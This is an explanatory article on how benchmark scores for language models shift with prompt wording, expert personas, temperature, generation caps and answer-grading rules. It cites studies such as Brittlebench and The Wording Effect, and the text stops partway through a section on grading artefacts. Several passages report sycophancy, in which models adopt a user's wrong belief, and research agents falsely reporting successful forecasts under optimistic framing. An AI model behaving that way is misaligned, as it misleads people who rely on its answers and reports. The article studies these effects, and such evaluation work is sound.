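# How prompt wording, expert personas and random sampling change measured language-model performance

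## How a benchmark question becomes a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and usually report the result as a single percentage. The same model can score differently depending on how the person running the test words each question, whether they tell the model that it is an expert, how much randomness they allow in its output, and how they find and mark the answer in its response.

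Evaluators have not settled on one way of making these decisions. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments from the US standards agency, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, but Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to the settings but could not say which ones, since developers often don't report the prompt and temperature they used. Gaps this wide are not typical. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, developers' scores on GPQA Diamond match those of independent runs.

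### Five benchmarks

Five benchmarks recur in research on these effects.

- MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) contains four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law.
- GPQA Diamond contains 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level.
- GSM8K contains grade-school word problems in arithmetic, 1,319 of them in its test set, each with a number as its answer.
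- SimpleQA contains short factual questions with one correct answer each, and a second language model marks the replies.
- MT-Bench contains 80 two-turn conversations on tasks such as writing and reasoning, and a second language model rates the replies from 1 to 10.

GPQA Diamond is the simplest benchmark to follow from question to score. It is a subset of GPQA, which has 448 questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that specialists in the relevant field scored 65% on GPQA, while skilled people from outside the field scored 34% after spending more than half an hour on each question with unrestricted web access. The Diamond subset keeps only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Random guessing gives an expected score of 25%.

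The best models now answer nearly every GPQA Diamond question correctly. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page lists a top score of 95.45% as of September 2026, and the company has stopped running the test on new models. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. A model at that level misses about seven of the 198 questions, so a better prompt has almost no room to raise its score. If a change in wording has only a small effect on such a model, this ceiling may be part of the reason.

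### From the file to the prompt

Each entry in a benchmark file is an item, which is one underlying question, however an evaluator words it. An invented example in the GPQA Diamond format is "Which planet in the Solar System has the shortest day?", with Jupiter as the correct answer and Saturn, Neptune and Earth as the three wrong options, or distractors.

A program first puts the answer options in order. Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* set-up does this with a fixed calculation on the question's text, so the options for a given question always appear in the same order. Suppose Jupiter is option B.

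The program then inserts the question and options into a template, a fixed piece of text with gaps. Epoch AI compared the templates for GPQA Diamond in four public code libraries. EleutherAI's version begins with a request for the correct answer and ends with "Let's think step by step". The template in OpenAI's simple-evals library includes instructions to think step by step and to end with a line containing "Answer:" and a letter. Groq's openbench uses nearly the same wording but omits the step-by-step sentence, while a second OpenAI library puts the question first and the request for a letter after it. The correct answer is the same in all four, so they are wording variants of the same item. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answers or score change across such variants.

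The model usually receives the finished text in two parts, a system prompt with standing instructions and a user prompt with the question. In *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026), the system prompt introduces an exam on oil and gas geoscience and contains an instruction to answer with a single letter. The user prompt consists of the question, four labelled choices and "Answer:" on the last line. Epoch AI leaves the system prompt empty in its own runs.

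A persona preface, text that tells the model who it is, often goes into the system prompt. A prompt can add a persona and make other changes at the same time. *Evaluating Monolingual and Multilingual Large Language Models for Greek Question Answering* (2026) compares a plain instruction, a prompt that adds a role, and a prompt that adds the same role and a request for step-by-step reasoning. The third prompt differs from the plain instruction in two ways, so only a comparison with the second prompt isolates the effect of the reasoning request.

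### From the prompt to the reply

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. To produce the next token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable token. The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities:

`P(i) = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)`

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Suppose the planet question has only three possible tokens, B, A and C, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5 every logit is doubled, and the probabilities become about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the tokens,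 but lowering it from 1 to 0.5 makes B 7.4 times as probable as A instead of 2.7 times.

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next position. At T = 1, the model in the example would answer wrongly about one time in three, even though the right letter always has the highest probability.

Greedy decoding, also called temperature zero, always takes the most probable token. The formula cannot divide by zero, so the software simply picks the top token at this setting. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, B and A together reach 0.91, so C drops out, and the rescaled probabilities are 0.73 for B and 0.27 for A.

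Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, named greedy decoding and nucleus sampling as the two usual configurations, and observed that most evaluations relied on a single output per question. Defaults still vary among the four libraries that Epoch AI compared, with a temperature of 0.0 in one, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the other. When Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond under different prompts and temperatures, the averages ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread too small to distinguish from chance with 198 questions. Even at temperature zero, replies can differ because of effects such as the way a provider groups requests together. This variation under settings that should give identical output is called nondeterminism.

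Few models now answer a hard question with just a letter. A chain of thought is a written series of intermediate steps before the answer, and the step-by-step instructions in the templates are meant to produce one. In a reasoning mode, the model generates these steps by default, often hidden from the user, and an effort setting controls how much reasoning it does. OpenAI's developer documentation lists seven levels, from "none" to "max". According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users cannot turn reasoning off on that model, and a request that does not specify effort runs at medium, whereas the same request to Claude Opus 5 ran at high. An evaluator who compares the two models using old code that does not set effort would therefore run them at different levels.

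Some of these models also no longer let evaluators choose greedy decoding. According to OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 accept requests that set temperature or top-p but ignore the values without returning an error. A log for either model could therefore record "temperature 0" for a run in which that setting had no effect.

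Another easily overlooked setting, the generation cap, is the largest number of tokens that the software lets the model produce, and it can greatly lower a score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran the open model Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with greedy decoding and changed only the cap. At 8 tokens the score was 0.08%. At 256 tokens it was 51.55%, with 59.2% of replies cut off, and at 1,024 tokens it was 93.18%, with almost none cut off. In a separate run with reasoning mode on and a cap of 256, the model's reasoning used up all the tokens and the score was 8.4%. When many replies are cut off, a low score is very weak evidence about the model's ability to do arithmetic.

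### From the reply to the mark

Suppose the model works through the length of each planet's day and ends with "Answer: B". A grader, which can be a rule, program or model, then extracts the answer and marks it right or wrong. For multiple-choice questions, the grader is usually a regular expression, a search pattern that looks for something like "Answer:" followed by a letter. Here it finds B, which matches the answer key, so the item scores 1.

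If the reply had ended with "so it must be Jupiter", a strict pattern would have found no letter. *FormationEval* counts such a reply as a wrong answer. *Promptception* (2025), a study of models that handle images as well as text, uses a second model to infer the intended letter and counts the reply as wrong only if it remains unresolved. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) uses a similar fallback.

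Under the strict policy, a score depends on both knowing the answer and following the format. Epoch AI, which gives no points for answers outside the required form, recorded 15% for Yi-34B-Chat on GPQA Diamond, well below the 25% expected from blind guessing, and attributed the low score to bad formatting. A model that guessed every answer and formatted 60% of them properly would also score 15% on average.

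Verma tested how much the extraction rule alone can change a score by applying three rules to the same Qwen3-8B replies to GSM8K. Taking the last number in each reply gave 90.37%, and taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which searched for equals signs and phrases such as "answer is", often picked up intermediate arithmetic and gave 54.59%. These are three rough rules applied to one model's output, so the 36-point gap doesn't estimate the usual error, but it does show that the choice of extraction rule can substantially affect a score.

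Even a flawless extractor takes only the final answer from a reply, so faulty reasoning can still earn a correct mark. Song and colleagues give an example from GSM8K in which a boy's parents have paid 60 dollars for ten karate classes and will not sign him up again if the cost is more than 10 dollars per class attended. He can miss four classes, because he has to attend six. With greedy decoding, Qwen2-7B-Instruct calculated a price of 6 dollars per class, subtracted that 6 from the ten classes, and got four, which was marked correct. When the researchers sampled 128 replies to the same problem, 89% were wrong.

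Some multiple-choice evaluations avoid extraction by not asking for a written reply. The program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the highest as the answer. This works only if the next token should be a letter. Verma tried both methods on 1,000 MMLU questions with a model recorded as Qwen3-14B. Written replies scored 77.2%, or 75.2% when the prompt included five worked examples. Probability scoring with a plain prompt and five examples scored 75.8%. Probability scoring after a chat template, which formats text as a conversation, scored only 21.1% because the letter did not reliably come first. The gap between written replies and probability scoring after a chat template was 12.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 on Mistral-7B, so no single correction would fix the scores for every model.

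SimpleQA and MT-Bench need a language model as grader, because pattern matching cannot recognise every acceptable phrasing or judge an essay. The grader has its own prompt and settings. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, recommends checking such a grader against human judgements on a representative sample.

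The last step is to average the marks. One run of GPQA Diamond produces 198 marks of 0 or 1, and the score is their mean, so each question counts for about half a percentage point. Liquid AI asks each question five times at temperature 0.6 and averages all 990 marks. If the model correctly picks Jupiter in four of the five attempts, the planet question has an average mark of 0.8.

### The score as a function

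The whole procedure fits in one line:

`score = f(model, items, wording, preface, decoding settings, random draw, grader)`

Most leaderboard readers want to know about only the first of these inputs. A fair comparison of two models requires holding the other inputs fixed, or at least showing that they do not affect the score. Verma gives similar advice for MMLU in more detail, covering even the order of the worked examples and the version of the evaluation software.

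Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to draw an ability out of a model, including the choice of wording, role, examples, tools, settings and number of attempts. The techniques in the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include giving a model access to a command line, choosing the best of several replies, and having copies of a model criticise one another. The British institute looks for the best performance it can get because it tests models for dangerous abilities, and a poorly written prompt could make a capable model look harmless. For someone choosing a model for a help desk, it is more useful to know how the model performs with ordinary prompts.

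The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that grading should stay the same across models. Prompts and settings may vary if the aim is to find out what each model can do, as long as evaluators tune them on items that are not used for the reported score. Otherwise, the tuning can fit quirks of the test questions, inflating the score.

Experiments can measure how much each input changes the score when the others are held fixed. An evaluator can also repeat the random draw by asking the same question again, which may help detect fabrications. These are specific details, such as a citation, date or package name, that a model invents and presents as fact. An invented citation may change on the second attempt, which would reveal the fabrication, or it may come back word for word. How much repeated answers can reveal about fabrications depends on how often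 each of these happens.

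## Rewording a question without changing what it asks

To measure prompt sensitivity, an evaluator first has to decide when two prompts ask the same question. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) studies how small changes to benchmark questions affect language models. It treats a change as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the new version still contains everything needed to reach it.

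Two wordings count as the same item if a person would expect the same answer to both, even if the model receives different tokens. For example, a misspelled word may break into completely different tokens from the original without changing the answer.

### Four difficult cases

Most typos don't change what a question means. "Which planet in the Solar System has the shrotest day?" still clearly has the answer Jupiter. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5 to check 2,400 questions altered by typos, deleted words, merged words or split words, and it flagged five that had lost crucial information. Three human experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them 94% of the time. In the rare failures, the damage was to words that determine a question's logic, such as "greater than", or the "of" in a statement about quantities.

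Reordering the options also preserves what a question asks, as long as the answer key is updated to match. If the correct answer, Jupiter, moves from B to D, the key must change to D. This doesn't work if an option refers to others by letter, such as "both A and B". The order of the options can itself affect accuracy, so Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) kept it fixed in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* to measure the effect of phrasing alone.

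A paraphrase can pass the test of having the same answer and still make the question easier. "Which planet spins once on its axis in the least time?" has the same answer as the original, but it spells out what "day" means. Researchers usually use a language model to write paraphrases, and the model may make a confusing sentence clearer. When GPT-4o freely paraphrased the questions in Brittlebench, the average accuracy of the small open model Llama-3.1-8B rose from 43.5% to 46.7%. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have standardised the language in a way that suits other models.

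The hardest case is a leading question, such as "I'm fairly sure it's Saturn, but which planet has the shortest day?" The correct answer is still Jupiter and no information is missing, so the prompt technically asks the same question. But it adds a claim about the answer, which someone who knew little about planets could reasonably take into account.

The test must therefore also require that the change adds nothing that bears on the answer. Pure rewording meets both conditions. Framing adds a claim or expectation about the answer, and a procedural instruction, such as "think step by step", changes how the model works on the question. Many experiments combine these kinds of change, which makes their overall results harder to interpret.

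### Early findings on format and phrasing

Sclar and colleagues (2024, summarised in Sadrieh's 2026 thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*) varied only the formatting of prompts, such as separators, capital letters and spacing. They found that accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning. That gap, on LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023, was the largest of many comparisons, so it does not indicate the effect of a typical change of format.

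Also in 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues paraphrased the instructions for 39 tasks and tested 20 models. The choice of paraphrase changed both the models' scores and their ranking. Cao and colleagues found that same year that larger models were not necessarily more consistent across prompts. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-chat scored 9.38% with its worst prompt, about 45 points below its best. Its results varied slightly more across prompts than those of the 7-billion version.

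### Brittlebench

These early results came mostly from open models that are several generations old. Brittlebench includes two much stronger commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and the August 2025 version of GPT-5, along with six open-weight (downloadable) models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. Its main comparison uses six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA, ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (mathematics) and LogiQA (logic).

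Romanou and colleagues made four types of change.

- Word-level changes introduce typos, delete common words such as "of", merge or split words, or insert extra spaces.
- Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing uses GPT-4o to change the vocabulary, the sentence structure or the question as a whole.

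Some of these changes are severe. At the default setting, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo. Augmentation adds material to the prompt, so it is not pure rewording.

On the unchanged questions, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 78.6% and GPT-5 74.0%. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost under the most harmful change of each type, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
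|---|---|---|
| Word-level | 6.49 | 9.32 |
| Padding | 1.87 | 0.77 |
| Augmentation | 1.56 | 4.75 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.38 | 5.66 |

Because each row gives the worst result in its group, the table overstates the effect of a typical change. Claude's 6.49-point loss came from inserting long runs of spaces. It lost 4.28 points from typos, 1.92 from merged words, and only 0.19 from spaces around punctuation.

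Paraphrasing barely affected Claude, but GPT-5 lost between 4.55 and 5.66 points under each of the three kinds of paraphrase. The size of GPT-5's loss is very uncertain because it varied widely between benchmarks. The 95% interval for the largest loss runs from 0.69 to 12.35 points. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, and Romanou and colleagues regard its results as a lower bound on its ability.

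Some open-weight models lost much more. Putting quotation marks around the prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 43.5% to 21.9%, about the level of guessing. Part of that drop may come from replies in which the program could not find an answer. Changes can also add up. Applying two in a row to MMLU questions lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by as much as 45%.

The largest losses came on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. Word-level changes reduced Qwen-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%, because the model copied the broken words into its code, which then failed to run. A human programmer would probably have repaired the names, so this is a weakness. But the logic of the broken programs was often intact, so the low score doesn't show that the model misunderstood the tasks.

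#### Changes in ranking

Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after each change. A single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. The two commercial models were not part of this comparison.

Most of the reordering was modest. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, with 1 meaning they are identical. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of six models lowers it to 0.94. The average correlation was between 0.84 and 0.89 for paraphrases and 0.82 for typos, equivalent to two or three such swaps. Quotation marks and line breaks reordered the models more, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63.

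Lunardi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each question in six multiple-choice benchmarks, and tested 34 models. Scores fell significantly, but the rankings stayed relatively stable. This is compatible with the previous result, although it sounds like the opposite. The models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, and losing a few points rarely changes the order of models that are far apart. A single wording is often enough to show that one model is much better than another, but it is weak evidence about which of two similar models is better.

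#### Splitting the variation into two parts

Brittlebench also includes an estimate of how much of the variation in a model's marks comes from the questions and how much from the wording. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the item, and P the wording variant. The total variance of the marks splits as follows:

`Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]`

The first term, the item part, measures how much the items' average marks differ, with each average taken over all wordings of the item. The second term, the prompt part, measures how much the marks for the same item vary between wordings, averaged over the items.

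Suppose a model answers two items, each worded four ways. It gets the first item right every time and the second right under two of the four wordings. The item averages are 1 and 0.5, and their variance, the item part, is 0.0625. The variance across wordings is 0 for the first item and 0.25 for the second, and the average of these, the prompt part, is 0.125. The total variance is 0.1875, and wording accounts for two-thirds of it.

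Romanou and colleagues call this fraction the brittleness score. It was about half for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. On MMLU and GPQA, the prompt accounted for over half of the variance across all the models.

A benchmark score can be stable even when the brittleness score is high. Suppose a model gets 98 out of 100 items right under every wording, and the other two right under half the wordings. Its average score is 99%, and no wording can move its score more than a point from that average. Yet the prompt part is still about half of the variance, because the total variance is so small. This helps explain the MMLU result, since many models now get most MMLU questions right.

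The prompt part is also an upper bound, because the models answered each version of each question only once. Suppose wording makes no difference to a question, but the model has a 70% chance of getting it right on any attempt. Over many wordings, about 70% of the answers will score 1 and the rest 0, giving a variance of 0.21. The calculation assigns all of this variance to the prompt part, although it is entirely due to chance. Separating the effect of wording from chance would require several runs of each version. Romanou and colleagues ran Claude at temperature zero, which limits this problem, but its answers can still vary between runs. The bound also applies only to the changes they chose, and heavier typos would raise it.

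#### What happens inside the model

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a possible explanation for these effects, based on small models with up to 4 billion parameters. A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers, each of which turns it into a new list of numbers called a hidden state. If h₀ and h₁ are the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, the difference in the log probability of the next token is limited approximately by:

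`|Δ log p| ≤ ‖gradient at h₀‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖`

The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the hidden state. If a model represented the two prompts almost identically, the second factor, the difference between their hidden states, would be close to zero and the outputs would have to match. Liu and Chu instead found that in Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from nearly zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last ones.

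A loose limit allows outputs to differ but doesn't cause them to, so this measurement alone doesn't show why they differ. Liu and Chu got better evidence from a second experiment, in which forcing the two hidden states to be equal at one layer consistently reduced prompt sensitivity. Nobody has shown that the same mechanism explains the smaller effects in large commercial models.

### Worst, reported and best accuracy

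Brittlebench applies one change to all the questions and measures the average drop in performance. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) instead tests many versions of each question. The researchers took 500 questions each from GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard, a set of difficult mathematics problems. They used one language model to write variants and a second to discard any whose answer had changed, which left about 20 per question. Eight open-weight models with 7 to 34 billion parameters then answered each version once at temperature zero.

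The researchers calculated three scores. Reported accuracy uses only the original wording, as an ordinary benchmark does. Best accuracy counts a question as correct if the model gets at least one version right, and worst accuracy counts it only if the model gets every version right. The table shows four of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark.

| Model | Benchmark | Worst | Reported | Best |
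|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | GSM8K | 38.0% | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| Phi-4 | GSM8K | 38.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MMLU | 23.4% | 81.2% | 97.0% |
| Mistral-7B | MATH-Hard | 0.0% | 9.0% | 46.6% |

Across all 24 combinations, the gap between worst and best accuracy averaged 74.7 points. This is far larger than any gap in the Brittlebench table, mainly because of how the researchers count. Worst accuracy counts a question as right only if the model gets all 21 versions right. A model with a 95% chance of getting each version right would do this only 34% of the time if its mistakes were independent. A model with a worst accuracy of 38% could therefore still score highly on every individual wording.

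The results are easier to interpret when each kind of change is considered separately. With all models and benchmarks pooled, adding whitespace turned 11.7% of correct answers into wrong ones, while breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions turned 48.9% into wrong ones. Some of the 11.7% could be due to nondeterminism, since the models answered each version only once.

Thakur and colleagues also found that when the wording changes, strong models lose more correct answers than they gain, while weak models often gain more than they lose. They conclude that the scores of the best models depend most on wording. Much of this pattern follows from the starting scores, however, because a model that starts at 93% can gain at most 7 points but can lose up to 93.

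Some variants also change more than the wording, by recasting the problem for a chef or a detective, removing content or adding ambiguity. The researchers used language models to check that the answer had not changed and to mark the replies, but did not compare either step with human judgement. The average share of questions that went from right to wrong ranged from 34.0% to 45.9%, depending on which models wrote the variants, checked them and marked the replies.

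One of the paper's examples may have changed what the question asks. A GSM8K problem gives the thicknesses of some books and asks for the total, and Phi-4 correctly answered 188 mm. The reworded version is a string of questions, beginning with how much thinner the third book is than the second. Phi-4 replied that there was not enough information, which was marked wrong. The abridged version printed in the paper contains no thicknesses, and if the full version also lacked them, Phi-4's reply was correct.

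In a more convincing example, Qwen3-8B correctly calculated the cost of 4 apples at $3 each and 2 oranges at $5 each when the question was plainly rephrased, but got it wrong when the question described a customer buying the same fruit at a farmers' market. Both versions included every number it needed.

Thakur and colleagues grouped reworded problems by how much their length had changed, to check whether rewording simply made them easier or harder. Models lost 19.6% of their correct answers when the length stayed about the same, 28.9% when the problem got shorter, and 34.7% when it more than doubled. Simplification is therefore an unlikely cause of the losses. It could still explain some of the gains, since a clearer sentence can be the same length as a confusing one.

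### Framing that adds an expectation

A prompt can suggest an answer without changing the facts of the problem. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, tested the effect of such suggestions on three commercial models working as research agents, which write and run code to analyse data. Each agent received simulated monthly investment returns and eight possible predictors, and had to report whether it could build a forecast that beat the historical average.

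The agents analysed the same 160 data sets under three sets of instructions. One was neutral, one added a sentence stating that earlier research pointed to a real signal, and one added a sentence stating that this kind of forecasting was very unlikely to work. The table shows how often each agent reported that its forecast would beat the average.

| Agent | Sceptical | Neutral | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
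| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

One sentence therefore changed the rate by 29 to 53 points. Some patterns in the simulated data repeated, a flaw that a few of the agents' forecasts exploited. Terra's gap shrank from 53 to 42 points when Liu counted every such case against the effect. Chance is not a plausible explanation either, because in a separate set of repeated runs, two runs on the same data disagreed only 12% to 20% of the time.

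All three instructions came with the same data sets, so in a basic sense they asked the same question. But a sentence about earlier research is evidence, and a careful human analyst would give it some weight too. The result is worrying because the optimistic sentence also led to more positive reports on data with no signal.

#### When the user suggests an answer

Users more commonly frame a question by stating their own opinion. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three Chinese models for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's views even when those views are wrong. They used 12,165 yes/no questions from real web searches, asked each one with and without a sentence such as "I believe the answer is No", and ran each model with reasoning on and off.

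A wrong belief lowered accuracy in five of the six settings, by up to 5.2 points, and barely changed it in the sixth, the model Doubao with reasoning on. More answers changed than these net figures suggest. The models could also answer "uncertain", and without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 12.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones and a further 18.4% to "uncertain". Other answers must have become correct, or its overall accuracy would have fallen much further.

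Reasoning made all three models less likely to change a correct answer to "uncertain", but more likely to adopt the user's mistake when they had initially been uncertain. With reasoning on, Qwen-Plus adopted the mistake for 56.1% of its initially uncertain answers. Adding an instruction to judge the facts independently raised Qwen's accuracy by up to 7.2 points, but did not help DeepSeek or Doubao.

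The effect can be larger in other settings. In an experiment in *Check My Work?* (2025), a student mentions a possible answer while asking for help. A correct suggestion raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1-nano by 14.7%, and an incorrect one lowered it by 15%. Accuracy changed much less for the full-sized models in the same family. Training matters as well as size. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), both ordinary models and versions trained to sound warmer made more errors when a question came with a wrong belief, and the warmer versions were more likely to agree with the user.

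Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that a tendency to please the user explains at most part of this. They added false claims to multiple-choice questions that four recent models had answered correctly, and varied who made the claim. Claims from an expert or reference work swayed the models more than claims from the user did, and sources described as having a better track record swayed them more than those with a worse one. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference.

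The same study shows why models should not be rewarded for ignoring framing altogether. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted suggestions from credible sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of the suggestions in this comparison were correct, so some of Opus 5's apparent independence was a failure to accept good corrections. Ideally, a model should give the same answer under every pure rewording of a question but respond to evidence in proportion to its strength. Averaging the two kinds of change into one sensitivity score would penalise a model for responding appropriately to evidence.

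### Instructions that change the procedure

"Let's think step by step" changes how the model reaches an answer without giving it any information about what the answer is. If the model gives its answer first, that answer cannot draw on any working that follows.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the technique to two papers from 2022. Wei and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt to get models to write out their reasoning. Kojima and colleagues then showed that the single sentence could get them to do this without examples. At the time, models tended to answer directly, and having them write out the steps substantially improved their performance on arithmetic and other reasoning tasks.

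Pushkin and colleagues tested the sentence again on GSM8K with three newer but fairly small models.

| Model | Question only | With "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 81.4% |
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% |

The general-purpose Llama model gained 14.1 points, while the other two, which had more training in mathematics, gained only 2.3 each. One of Llama's replies shows the kind of error the sentence can prevent. On a problem about how much water is in a mixture of two drinks, Llama began with "16 liters", calculated the correct answer of 15 partway through its explanation, and then returned to 16. Mathstral worked through the same problem in order without being asked to, and got it right.

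Step-by-step prompting also helped Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly, raising its accuracy on unaltered Brittlebench questions from 92.0% to 93.0%. These figures are higher than Claude's average in the main comparison, partly because they exclude replies from which the program couldn't extract an answer. The prompt made Claude only slightly less sensitive to wording. The most harmful word-level changes lowered its accuracy by 2.79 points without step-by-step prompting and by 2.38 points with it.

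Models with a reasoning mode work in steps by default, so telling them to do so may not help. Salah and Muneer (2026), in *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested this by giving Grok-4.1 39 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, with and without "Solve this step by step", at four temperatures. With reasoning on, the number of correct answers was as follows.

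| Temperature | Problem only | With "Solve this step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 21 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 23 | 21 |
| 0.7 | 23 | 20 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 23 |

Over all four temperatures, Grok got 87 of 156 answers right without the instruction and 85 with it. Salah and Muneer see a pattern in which the instruction hurts at moderate temperatures and helps at the highest one, but there is too little evidence for this. Grok answered each problem once per setting, and the largest gap is three problems.

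Across both prompts and all four temperatures, Grok solved 23 of 312 problems with reasoning mode off and 172 with it on. Working through a problem in steps still matters a great deal, but on a model like this, the evaluator controls it with a setting rather than the wording of the prompt.

Step-by-step prompts may even do harm on some tasks. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, cites research in which they significantly lowered the performance of reasoning models on tasks from cognitive psychology. The guide itself advises telling such models to "think hard". In its example, ChatGPT spent less than five seconds counting the references in a document and got the number wrong, then got it right in a new conversation after thinking for about 400 seconds. This is a single case, but it suggests that the time a model spends on a question can vary between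 conversations unless the evaluator holds it constant.

Other procedural instructions still have large effects on current models. In a second experiment, Liu told the research agents to report success only if they could reject the hypothesis of no signal at the 5% significance level, after correcting for every model they had tried. False reports of success fell from 34% to 3% for Claude Opus 5.5, from 20% to zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 41% to 1% for GPT-6.1 Terra. But when the data did contain a weak predictor, the agents missed it more often. Their reports of success fell from 74% to 45% for Opus, from 59% to 6% for Sol, and from 71% to 15% for Terra. The instruction made the agents more cautious, and an evaluator who looked only at false reports would have mistaken this for greater skill.

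## Whether the differences come from the model or from the grading

A model's score can fall even when it gets no more answers wrong. Some researchers argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity is an artefact of grading. They say a new wording changes the form of the model's answers, and a rigid grader then marks correct answers in that form as wrong.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly under each of two wordings. Under the first, the grader recognises every correct answer and the score is 80. Under the second, the model often writes "Jupiter" where the grader expects "B", and the grader misses 15% of the correct answers. That is 12 of the 80, so the score is 68. If the grader never accepts a wrong answer, then:

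`score = share answered correctly × (1 − share of correct answers missed)`

Rankings can change in the same way. A second model that answers only 75 questions correctly but always gives the letter would score below the first model under one wording and above it under the other.

### Evidence for the artefact argument

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. The multiple-choice templates differed in their instructions, in whether they labelled the options with letters or numbers, and in whether they asked for a particular answer format. The researchers scored the replies with the usual automatic rules, and then with an LLM judge, a language model that was given the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decided whether the reply matched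 the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a school science benchmark, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under rule-based grading ranged from 25%, the level of guessing, to 90% across prompt templates. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points with rule-based grading and 0.5 with the judge. Model rankings were also more stable with the judge. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, with the same models in both columns.

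| Benchmark | Rules | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

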